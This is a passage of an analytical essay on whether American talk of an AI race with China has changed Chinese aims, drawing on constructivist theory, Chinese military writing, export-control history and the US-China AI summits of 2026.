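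The evidence suggests that Biden's officials meant what they said. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters who found these officials "unusually blunt in private" about keeping China from getting ahead. Officials who were only pretending to worry would have had less reason to pretend off the record, although a conversation with a reporter is never fully private.

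The critics have connections of their own. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, used to be called Open Philanthropy. Under that name it gave OpenAI $30 million and funded two of the think tanks that shaped Biden's policy.

Sincerity matters here because, as Biggs argued, a prophecy is self-fulfilling only if the belief causes the conduct. If a company would have fought safety rules anyway, its talk about China did not cause it to fight them. But that talk may still have changed what senators did. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and finds a theme it calls "AI nationalism", in which industry witnesses linked unhindered development to American values and a number of senators then did the same. The witnesses seem to have influenced the senators, though some senators may already have agreed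 with them.

One witness at those hearings, the chief executive of a small AI company, warned against adopting the regulations that China had put in place. Sacks later complained that Biden's rules had held American companies back without anyone asking "whether China would do the same". The witness implied that China regulates too much, while Sacks implied that it may not regulate at all. Both could be partly right, since China regulates some things strictly and others hardly at all. A listener would take the same advice from both, to regulate less, but would not get a clear idea of what China does.

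### Counting the talk

The best measurement of competitive language about AI was published in 2020 and covers only 2012 to 2019. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied more than 4,000 English-language articles from the news agency Reuters and two American publications, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. It looked for passages that described AI as a contest between governments or companies, whether with military words such as "arms race" or with phrases such as "battle for talent". It then classified each use by whether its purpose was to explain the world, motivate people to change something, or criticise the framing.

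The number of articles with such language rose over the period, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015 because the total grew faster after that. Most writers used the language to explain, though a growing share used it to motivate or criticise. In the United States, the people who most often used it to motivate came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. Abroad, they came mostly from the French and Russian governments.

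The peak came two years before China's plan, so reporters did not need China to describe AI as a contest. But the study also counted rivalry between companies, so its figures don't show how often writers meant the United States and China. Its data also end three years before ChatGPT's release. As of October 2026 nobody seems to have published a comparable count for the years since, so the widespread impression that race talk has taken over Washington rests on examples, though there are many of them.

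He and Heeks reviewed 62 academic publications that used the phrase "AI cold war", along with major policy documents, to see how writers justified or attacked it. Because they selected publications by the phrase, their review does not measure how common it is. Writers who accept the phrase point out that most AI has both civilian and military uses, that software is harder to keep inside a border than missiles are, and that both governments are funding military AI. Critics reply that Americans have exaggerated China's strength, as they exaggerated the Soviet Union's in the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, and that talk of threats is self-reinforcing.

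### The case for calling it a race

Defenders of the framing can cite what China's own leaders and military experts have said. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Chinese Communist Party's Politburo that AI was a strategic technology and that the country had to master advanced chips and basic software. Chinese military experts quoted by He and Heeks call AI-enabled combat a "focal point in major power competition", and the army is preparing for what it calls intelligentized warfare. Chhabra argued that Beijing wants to stop depending on other countries' technology while making them depend on China's.

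China has also been catching up. He and Heeks cite a count, published in 2024, of 61 notable AI models from the United States and 15 from China. ITIF's *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power* (2026) lists 50 and 30 for 2025, and reports that China leads in research publications, citations and patents granted. ITIF is a think tank that takes money from technology companies, but the change is large enough to weaken the old complaint that Americans were inventing a competitor.

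For many defenders, the remaining gap matters most. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said at a hearing that the United States must keep a "decisive lead". AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* reports this, along with testimony by the technology executive Dmitri Alperovitch that AI would transform "every battlefield". If they are right, a small difference in capability could decide a war over Taiwan, and a government would still be in the competition even if it declined to mention it.

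This is a strong case for two of the five claims, that China is a serious contestant and that it is competing hard for technological leadership and military strength. The case for a single finish line is weaker. Chan, a China specialist, testified to the House that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole are running several different AI races, though companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI. China's main AI strategy, known as AI+, does not mention AGI, and Transformer reports no sign of the state gathering computing power in one place to build it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, questions whether any race to AGI was under way at the time. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay by the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl, calls the premise of one finish line and one victor misleading.

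The claim that the winner would gain lasting dominance is the hardest to judge, because nobody has built the technology that is supposed to make it possible. A defender of the claim can fairly say that this uncertainty is a reason to be wary of coming second.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the story of a race for global dominance a fiction, at least at first and to a significant extent still. It does seem to be a fiction that both governments are trying to win a race to AGI, but China still seems to be competing. Graylin, who criticises the race framing, accepts that the competition is real.

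Even an accurate description can affect events. A true report that Merton's bank was short of cash, for example, could have started a run. But a prophecy is self-fulfilling only if it was false at first, so calling the race framing self-fulfilling requires evidence that some important part of it was false when Americans adopted it. China's conduct in 2026 can't settle whether it was, because American policy may have helped to produce that conduct.

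### Rivals closer to home

American companies would be moving fast even if nobody had mentioned China, because OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others compete for the same customers, engineers and investors. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the race to AGI, so far as there is one, is mainly among these companies. Spending figures support this view. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. It put the combined 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion, and the companies have since raised them.

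The race framing therefore probably explains less of the speed than its critics suggest. It more plausibly explains government decisions, such as which safety rules to drop and how much military AI to buy. Competition between OpenAI and Google can explain the data centres, but not the licences American companies need to sell advanced chips to China.

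## Whether the race framing has changed what China intends

Chinese officials hear American speeches about winning the AI race, and American chip licences affect Chinese companies. Critics of the race framing worry that such talk could give China a goal it did not have. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from those of an actual race. They accepted that the talk also reflected real changes, including China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI.

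According to Transformer, the race story that Ó hÉigeartaigh now calls a "dangerous fiction" could make itself true. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, explained how. American companies address their warnings about China to officials in Washington, but people in Beijing can read them too. If China's leaders came to believe that whoever falls behind in AI will be permanently subject to whoever leads, they would have good reason to catch up at almost any cost. If they thought they could not catch up, they might try to stop everyone else, for instance by disrupting chip production in Taiwan. (Werner is no dove, and agrees that AI is too powerful to let rivals have the advantage.)

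Rendall and colleagues wrote more cautiously in October 2026 that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. They cite Werner for this, so the claim rests on reasoning about how Chinese leaders would react, not on a record of how they have reacted. Verity Harding, the first global head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, is bolder. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* quotes her calling the framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy that fosters nationalism". The project she directs at Cambridge has produced an anthology of essays against it, the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026).

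The critics' two claims are in tension, because if China is still not racing to superintelligence, the prophecy has not come true nine years after Americans began to fear losing to China. Perhaps Chinese leaders don't believe the story, or American talk has little influence on what they want. The critics can answer that Washington began to treat AGI as the goal of the race only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and that a large state may need more than four years to adopt a new purpose. That is a fair answer, but it makes their claim a forecast that the race framing will change China's intentions.

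Niall Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, thinks two barely controlled races are already under way, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. If he is right, the critics would have to show that American talk of a race helped start the second.

### What came first

| When | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beats the Go champion Lee Se-dol. The White House publishes two reports on AI | Military writers begin to take a much greater interest in AI |
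| July 2017 | | The State Council publishes its plan to lead in AI by 2030 |
| October 2022 | The Biden administration restricts sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment | |
| 2023 | Washington tightens the restrictions in October | In April the Politburo calls for attention to "general AI". In July the government announces limits on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips |
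| 2024 | In November a congressional commission proposes a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI | In May the state sets up its third chip fund, worth $47.5 billion |
| 2025 | Washington blocks Nvidia's H20 chip in April, allows it again in July, and in December agrees to sales of the stronger H200 | In April Xi Jinping calls for self-reliance in AI. In the summer regulators discourage companies from buying the H20 |
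| March 2026 | | The 15th Five-Year Plan promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" |

In the 2017 plan, the State Council called AI a new focus of international competition and noted that the major developed countries were treating it as a national strategy. It set goals for China to keep pace with the leaders by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan. It also called for AI to support military command and decision-making.

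China's government described AI as an international competition, and said it meant to lead, before most of the American talk about a race with China, so that talk cannot have created the ambition. What Americans were doing with AI may still have influenced the plan, which followed the two White House reports by nine months. Gregory Allen and Elsa Kania, two American analysts, pointed out in 2017 how closely the plan resembled the reports, and argued that China was carrying out America's own strategy.

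The sequence after 2022 is harder to interpret. Xi made his call for self-reliance at a Politburo study session on AI, about ten days after Nvidia disclosed that it could no longer freely sell the H20 in China. He told officials to face up to the gap with the leading countries and mobilise national resources to close it, but also to concentrate on practical uses of AI. The speech was probably not a reply to the H20 decision, since the Politburo takes longer than ten days to arrange such a session and Xi had been saying much the same for years.

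### The United States as benchmark and model

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study from Lancaster University, is the best source on what Chinese strategists write about American AI. It covers 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022 whose titles contain the words for "intelligent" and "military". Most of the writers were military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts or academics.

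The first of these articles urged China to feel "some sense of urgency" about American software for military decisions. Few others followed until 2015. By then the Pentagon had announced its "Third Offset" strategy, which many Chinese writers took as a plan to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia. AlphaGo's victories came soon afterwards. Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, and they name it more often than all other countries combined.

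In these articles, the writers measure how far China is behind the United States and recommend that China adopt American plans, weapons and even vocabulary. They show considerable admiration for American AI and write far more about catching up than about overtaking. A few thought China was also behind Israel and Russia in putting AI to practical military use.

This fits Wendt's idea of imitation at least as well as it fits reflected appraisal. Reflected appraisal would require Chinese strategists to see China as Americans see it, but they mostly compare China with the United States. The most cited of the 140 articles concerns AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. DeepMind did not build it as a threat to China or as a friendly gesture. The officers who studied it wanted what a successful rival had, like the leaders of the second republic, who copied Ego's fleet although Ego's ships had never visited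 them.

Some Chinese observers also saw American plans as dangerous to China. Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that the Third Offset was meant to widen the gap with potential opponents, and that "being backward means being under the control of others". Hu Xiaofeng, of the Chinese military's National Defence University, feared that a country that fell behind in military AI might never recover, because a war could come first. Both men express fear and a wish to catch up, which China could have without adopting a new aim.

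Wang's employer makes defence electronics, so he had the same reason to sound the alarm as the American contractors who warned about China. A few writers urged caution, but nearly all the others wanted the army to adopt AI faster. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that rushing AI into the army based on vague hopes would bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

The study relies on open publications, which do not state the Chinese military's official position. These sources stop in 2022, when the chip controls had barely begun and few people in Washington were talking about a race to AGI. The study can therefore show how American AI affected Chinese strategists, but not how the later race framing did.

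One could separate imitation from hostile reflection by extending the count of Chinese writing about military AI. A rise after American successes, such as a new model, would favor imitation, while a rise after American threats and restrictions would favor hostile reflection. The first surge doesn't distinguish between the two, because the Third Offset and AlphaGo arrived within about 18 months of each other.

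### Conduct, fear, aims and self-image

Hostile treatment can change what a state does, how frightened it is, what it wants or how it sees itself. The evidence about China is much stronger for some of these changes than for others.

China's conduct has clearly changed. Werner lists the limits on gallium and germanium exports, faster work on Chinese chip-making tools, new tax incentives and the third chip fund. Chinese AI developers changed too. Before October 2022, most of them bought Nvidia's chips because they were the best, despite the government's calls for self-reliance. The US export controls gave them their own reasons to help Huawei and other Chinese suppliers improve.

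There is also good evidence that Chinese leaders have become more fearful. In March 2023, five months after the controls began, Xi told business delegates that Western countries led by the United States were engaged in "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. He rarely names the United States so directly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* mentions reports that Chinese authorities have warned leading AI figures against travelling to the United States, in case Americans press them for secrets or detain them as bargaining chips. Chinese officials had reason to worry about detention even without speeches about AI, because Canada had arrested Huawei's finance chief at American request in 2018.

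There is much less evidence that China's aims have changed. The most interesting piece is a phrase about AGI that the Politburo used in April 2023 and had not used in that way before. But the Chinese term for AGI also means "general-purpose AI", and Transformer reports that it suggests wide use across society more than the English term does. The phrase appeared five months after ChatGPT and well before the American proposal for a Manhattan Project, so envy of ChatGPT probably explains it better than anything Americans said about China.

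The March 2026 wording is also cautious, since the government promises to "explore development paths" without choosing one. The targets in its August 2025 AI+ policy are for adoption, with AI agents and smart devices reaching more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which many countries used without any one of them winning a race. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs a Beijing AGI institute, doubts that larger language models will get there and thinks a true AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

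Some Chinese companies are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), the aim that Americans attribute to the Chinese state. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective. But the sums invested are smaller than in the United States. Zhipu, which has the same goal, has raised about $2 billion, including from its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

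In January 2025, the Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank, promised to provide a trillion yuan in financing for AI and robotics over five years. *The three main doctrines* describes this as a government investment, but much of it is lending that companies have to repay, so it is weak evidence of how much the government wants superintelligence.

In a July 2024 interview, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said that Chinese AI could not remain a follower for ever, and that it differed from American AI in imitating rather than doing original work. This is a new way for a Chinese company to see itself, but Liang was comparing China with a country he admired. He also said that his real problem was the ban on advanced chips.

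### Words and export controls

China has responded almost entirely to American actions rather than to talk of a race. Beijing announced its limits on gallium and germanium exports nine months after the first chip controls, and set up its third chip fund six months before the proposal for a Manhattan Project. China would presumably have done much the same if Washington had imposed the same controls without mentioning a race, because companies that cannot buy chips have to make them or go without.

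The effect of American rhetoric is easier to separate from the effect of export controls when the two move in opposite directions, as they did in the summer of 2025. Washington let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then said on television that China was getting only America's fourth-best chip, and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In August the Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials had found his remarks insulting, and that regulators had then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

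If the report is right, an American official's remarks partly offset the effect of a friendlier American policy. But regulators also had other reasons to act: they had questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the H20 after American lawmakers proposed putting tracking technology in exported chips, and they wanted customers for Huawei. The remarks probably affected when and how firmly the regulators acted more than what they wanted.

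When the hostile treatment eased, China also did not simply go back to buying American chips. This could reflect a lasting change of aims, but it could equally be prudence, since a buyer whose supplier has cut it off twice will want another.

Words also affect how people interpret controls. Biden's officials said that the controls covered a small number of technologies with military uses. A Chinese official could believe that and still dislike them. After the White House announced a race for "global dominance", the same official had more reason to think the controls were meant to hold China down. This is the step in Wendt's model where Alter interprets Ego's action.

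Some direct evidence comes from a conference in Shanghai that the American researcher Samm Sacks was attending in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one remark at one meeting, and the speaker may have wanted Americans to hear it. But the effect it describes is plausible, and it is how Alter's officers gained influence over its merchants. American talk of dominance can weaken people in China who already favoured caution, even if it doesn't change any official's mind.

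The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing, either. Rendall and colleagues see the repeated loosening of chip controls, including the conditional sale of H200s, as a sign of this. In 2025, a Chinese analyst would have seen a determined rival in American speeches but an indecisive government in the export rules.

### Other reasons for China to want AI

China's drive for self-reliance is much older than the AI race. Mao Zedong made it a slogan in the 1940s, and it gained force in 1960 when the Soviet Union withdrew its technical experts from China. The state set up the first of its three chip funds in 2014. In April 2016 Xi told a meeting on internet policy that dependence on others for core technology was China's greatest hidden danger. American pressure already played some part, since the US government had stopped Intel from supplying chips for a Chinese supercomputer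 the year before, but American officials were not yet talking about an AI race with China.

The Communist Party also has its own reasons for its approach to AI. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* traces that approach to science's role in rescuing China from foreign aggression and internal collapse, and to an authoritarian state's need to control a large and quickly changing society. It also counts American pressure as an influence.

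This explanation is more compatible with constructivism than it looks. If Chinese leaders fear technological weakness because foreign powers once exploited it, then treatment by others did help to form what China wants. Those powers were mostly Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union, and most of them acted long before AI existed. Inayatullah and Blaney's objection to Wendt therefore applies here, because the United States is dealing with leaders whose fears were mostly formed by what other countries did.

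Economic aims may explain even more. China's working-age population is shrinking and its growth has slowed, and Transformer describes these as the most urgent concerns behind the AI+ policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh likewise argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* that China's strategy puts long-term development first. With these problems, China would want AI in its factories and hospitals even if it were not competing with the United States.

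China's military modernisation predates talk of an AI race. Its generals watched the American victory over Iraq in 1991 with alarm and spent the next 30 years trying to build forces that could fight such an army, above all over Taiwan. AI is the latest part of that effort. American military power has evidently shaped the effort a great deal, and speeches by American technology executives have hardly affected it.

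Commercial competition accounts for much of what the companies do. An analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Chinese developers as close behind American ones and finding customers abroad, including American ones, because anyone can download their models. Chinese developers also compete fiercely with each other. A developer in Hangzhou that releases a better model than a domestic rival gains users whether or not China is in a race with the United States.

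These reasons explain fairly well why China wants to be strong in AI and independent of foreign suppliers. They explain less well why it has hurried so much since 2022, and the chip controls are the obvious additional reason for that. Judging by the record so far, the race framing has played a modest part. It may have made Chinese officials more suspicious of the controls' purpose, and may have weakened the advocates of caution.

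### How Chinese ambitions changed American ones

The critics usually describe how American words shape Chinese aims, but China also influences American aims, and in some ways the evidence for that is better.

American defence and technology circles noticed the 2017 plan immediately. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS said the United States was at a "defining moment in history". That November, Eric Schmidt told a Washington audience that China would catch up by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030, noting that these dates were the Chinese government's own. But the plan promised less for 2020 and 2025 than he said, so Schmidt made it sound more threatening than it was.

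If Allen and Kania were right that much of China's plan came from American strategy, Americans were alarmed partly by their own government's ideas. White House officials had written in 2016 that AI deserved a national effort. Chinese officials agreed, and Americans then took the Chinese effort as proof of hostile ambition. But the Pentagon also had a good reason to worry about Chinese technology companies, because the plan made integrating military and civilian work on AI one of its six main tasks.

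American goals then became more ambitious. In September 2022, three weeks before the chip controls, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". This comes closer to a stated change of aim than anything in the Chinese record. But Sullivan may have wanted the larger lead only to keep the country safe, in which case he had changed the means but not the interest.

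Chinese progress also affects how far Americans will consider slowing AI development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reports that Amodei wanted democratic countries to slow only as far as they could without losing their lead over China. President Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, both answered calls for more caution by talking about staying ahead, an argument that would not have worked if Chinese AI had been five years behind.

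### What Beijing says about the race

China's government has adopted the critics' case. Chen's article appeared in the Global Times, which the Communist Party controls. It quotes Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, who said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder good AI governance. Two weeks later Beijing Review, another state publication, ran *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) by an outside contributor, Edemilson Paraná. He argues that American restrictions strengthen China's drive for self-reliance, that Chinese advances then convince Washington it needs more restrictions, and that this can happen even if neither side wants to escalate.

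Paraná's argument is good, and it restates the spiral model, in which nobody's aims have to change. But its appearance in a state magazine for foreign readers shows only what Beijing wants those readers to think. A China that wanted only safety would condemn the race framing, but so would one that hoped to dominate AI, because foreigners who blame the race on Washington may press Washington to lift the chip controls. The statement is therefore hardly evidence of either aim.

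Chen's article also quotes Ma Jihua, a technology analyst, as saying that China's progress in AI "will not be constrained by the US", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article. State newspapers like to print such claims. But if China's path depends so little on the United States, American talk of a race can hardly be making China into something it would not otherwise have become.

Xi's remarks to the Politburo are better evidence of China's intentions because officials have to act on them, although outsiders see them only in edited official summaries. For several years these summaries have stressed self-reliance, practical uses and the risks of AI, and none has announced a goal of reaching superintelligence before the United States.

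### What a change of aims would look like

Given that silence, if a future Five-Year Plan or Party congress made it a national goal to reach superintelligence first, outsiders could tell that the goal was new and when it was adopted. They would have more reason to believe the goal was real if the state also gathered computing power under central control, hid its leading laboratories and moved money away from the factories and hospitals that AI+ is supposed to serve. A secret programme would be harder to see, although its demand for chips and electricity might reveal it.

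Even this would not show that China wanted something different for its own sake, because a state that wants only safety may also race if its leaders think that losing would be permanent. In that case, Chinese leaders would have taken this belief from the race framing, and the prophecy of a race would have fulfilled itself without changing China's interests.

The better test is what China would do if it had nothing to fear from stopping. If the United States proposed a limit on the most powerful AI systems, with inspections that both sides could trust, a refusal would be evidence of what China intends only if the terms were fair. Almost any Chinese government would have a reason to reject an offer that froze China in second place. Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Chen that rules for AI should not become a tool to lock in existing advantages.

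How much a refusal reveals about China's intentions depends on the terms of the offer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Americans think there is a 0.3 probability that China is greedy. A greedy China would refuse a freeze that kept it behind with probability 0.95, and a security-seeking China would refuse with probability 0.9. By Bayes' rule, a refusal raises the American estimate only to 0.31. Now suppose the offer lets both countries rise to the same ceiling. A greedy China would refuse with probability 0.9, and a security-seeking China with probability 0.4, perhaps because its generals believed the inspectors were spies. In this case, a refusal raises the estimate to 0.49.

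Even if China refused such an offer, that would not show that American talk had made it greedy. We would also need to know that China would have accepted the same offer earlier, in 2020 for example, and nobody made such an offer then. Historians may one day find minutes in which Chinese officials discussed what they would do if the Americans stopped. If the officials favoured stopping too in the earlier minutes but pressing on in the later ones, their reasons would help show whether American speeches, American chip controls or ChatGPT had changed their minds.

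## What the argument implies for American and Chinese policy on AI

American and Chinese officials have to choose their policies long before any historian can read those minutes. They have to judge how likely their rival is to be hostile and how much harm each mistake would do. If their own policy can change the rival's aims, they also have to judge how hostile it will be after they have acted.

In the following illustration, an American government chooses between firmness (tight controls, talk of winning, no concessions) and restraint. "Hostile" means China would take advantage of American restraint. The numbers are invented and represent losses, so lower is better.

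| | China is hostile | China is peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| **Firmness** | 6 | 2 |
| **Restraint** | 10 | 0 |

Suppose first that there is a fixed 0.4 chance that China is hostile:

Firmness: 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6

Restraint: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4.0

Firmness is slightly better. But suppose that firmness itself raises the chance of hostility to 0.6, while restraint leaves it at 0.4:

Firmness: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4

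Restraint still costs 4.0, so it is now the better choice. The two cost the same if firmness raises the chance to exactly 0.5.

This reasoning sometimes favours firmness. The expected loss from firmness can never exceed 6, so if the chance of hostility is already above 0.6, firmness is better however much it antagonises China. Firmness is also better if exploitation would be catastrophic, as it would be if the winner of an AI race gained lasting dominance. If the loss from exploitation were 20 instead of 10, the expected loss from restraint would be 8, above the maximum for firmness.

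Firmness can also be a mistake without changing what China wants. If it only frightens a peaceful China into arming, the chance of hostility stays at 0.4, but the loss from being firm with a peaceful China rises above 2. Once that loss passes about 2.7, restraint is better. Much of the practical case against the race framing therefore needs only the spiral model, and there is better evidence that China has become more afraid than that its aims have changed. A change of aims would matter more later, because reassurance can calm a frightened rival, but a rival that has come to want America's decline would exploit it. The United States could therefore lose a great deal by waiting to reassure China.

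Nobody knows whether the chance of hostility is 0.4, or whether firmness would raise it to 0.6, only to 0.41, or not at all. Firmness might lower it, if Chinese officials who favour confrontation lose arguments at home when the United States looks strong. The losses of 10 and 2 are also guesses. The 10 depends on what advanced AI would do for the first country to have it, and the 2 depends partly on how dangerous it is to build AI in a hurry.

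### Four ways to change course

The easiest change would be for an American president to stop calling AI a race, which could be done while keeping every chip control in place. In Wendt's model, this would affect how Chinese officials interpret the controls, and it might help those in China who argue for safety rules. But a hostile government could use the same language, so the change would give Beijing very little evidence about American aims.

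A government can also change the role it assigns to the other side by raising a specific grievance without treating the other side as an enemy. For example, an American official can say that certain chips would help China's army without promising global dominance, a promise that casts China as an enemy. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, recommends a similar separation between managing the risks of AI and competing over what it can do. Xiao would start with small steps, such as technical exchanges on testing AI for safety and joint exercises on system failures.

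*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026 and kept chip controls out of the proposal. Within a week, both governments had announced an incident channel. Keeping the two issues separate for long may be harder, because many people in Beijing regard the chip controls as the best evidence of what Washington wants.

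Restraint that the other side can verify affects its beliefs and, if Wendt is right, eventually how it sees itself. Western governments could count the tanks Gorbachev withdrew. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They suggest sharing safety research, as the United States once shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They think this would signal a wish to cooperate. The signal would be weak, though the research would still be worth sharing, because even an American government determined to dominate would not want a Chinese laboratory to lose control of its AI.

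Finally, the two governments could name a danger they share, which Wendt called a common fate. Rendall and colleagues worry most about people losing control of AI that pursues goals nobody meant to give it. If that happened, it would hardly matter which country had built the system. Xiao describes a nearer danger, in which one side's malfunctioning AI could look like a deliberate attack and the other side would have very little time to find out whether it was.

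Governments can agree about a danger and still blame each other for it. Aschenbrenner used the risk of losing control of AI as a reason for the United States to race, because a country with a healthy lead could use some of it to work on safety. Nuclear war threatened both superpowers for decades without making them friends. Wendt thought a common fate would not be enough without self-restraint, so a shared danger is probably more useful as a reason for restraint than as a substitute for it.

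### The summits of 2026

Washington and Beijing tried some of this in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing and agreed with Xi to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", in the words of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Trump's first administration had called China a strategic competitor in 2017, so this was a new role, at least on paper. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) describes the phrase as a new Chinese attempt to frame the relationship, which the White House then echoed. The White House did not mention AI in its account, but Tsinghua University CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* reports that the two leaders also agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on it.

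The American interest in talks did not reassure everyone in China. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Alter's council could have misread the unarmed boat in the same way, though the Chinese writers may mainly have wanted to please readers at home.

Xi came to Washington in September, and the two governments announced the incident channel and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ mainly in what they call the dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had proposed a new one. China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree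 to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term.

The disagreement is slightly comic, but it could cause trouble. Researchers keep "superintelligence" for systems that nobody has yet built, while Trump uses his term for AI in general. An official with a faulty system on her hands would need to know whether she had an "SI incident" to report. In November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. (The "minimum guardrails" of the headline lack any official text to support them.)

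Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, judged that the September summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. A new dispute arose on 16 November, when the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which Chinese companies had been able to rent abroad. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

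Bessent afterwards told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither side put this in a written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Both governments had promised a session of the AI dialogue in November, but neither seems to have reported a formal one by the end of the month.

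The year was therefore a weak trial of recasting. The leaders changed their words and set up a channel, while American chip policy became stricter. Neither side gave up anything a hostile state would have been reluctant to lose. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) concluded in May that Xi appeared to want more time and strategic space, and to head off new tariffs and export controls. That is plausible, but China would want the same things if it wanted only safety.

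Pressure may also explain the thaw better than reassurance does. In 2025 China responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need, which gave the US government a good reason to be conciliatory.

The new role also seems to depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". The remark illustrates Copeland's worry about future leaders, which many Chinese specialists apparently share. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian-language summary of an essay in the American journal of that name, reports that these specialists expect rivalry to return once Trump leaves office, if not before.

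On Wendt's scale, a role that both sides expect to end with one president's term rests on self-interest at most. The first serious AI incident would be a better test, because officials would have to decide whether to use the channel and whether to believe what came through it.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

Some Americans want AI companies to slow down as long as the United States keeps its lead over China. Amodei took this position in September 2026, and Bessent takes a similar one on safeguards. In a CNBC interview, Bessent praised the agreement on military decisions and said American laboratories had to preserve their advantage.

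Many Americans see a single message in saying that AI is dangerous, that making it safe takes time, and that a lead over a less careful rival provides that time. A Chinese official is likely to hear two messages, that AI endangers everybody and that China must stay second. The first implies that China is a partner, while the second implies that every Chinese success threatens safety.

The condition also gives China only one reason to slow down, which is to make AI safer. If Chinese companies slowed, American ones could slow too and stay ahead. Safety might persuade leaders who fear losing control of AI more than they fear being second, but it would not persuade those who fear being second more, and they are the leaders Americans most need to persuade.

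American advocates could bring the two messages closer together by stating how large a lead they want, what they would use it for, and which limits they would accept themselves. Offering to slow down once China can no longer catch up would sound like a demand for surrender, but they could offer to put American and Chinese systems through the same tests, which would be reasonably clear.

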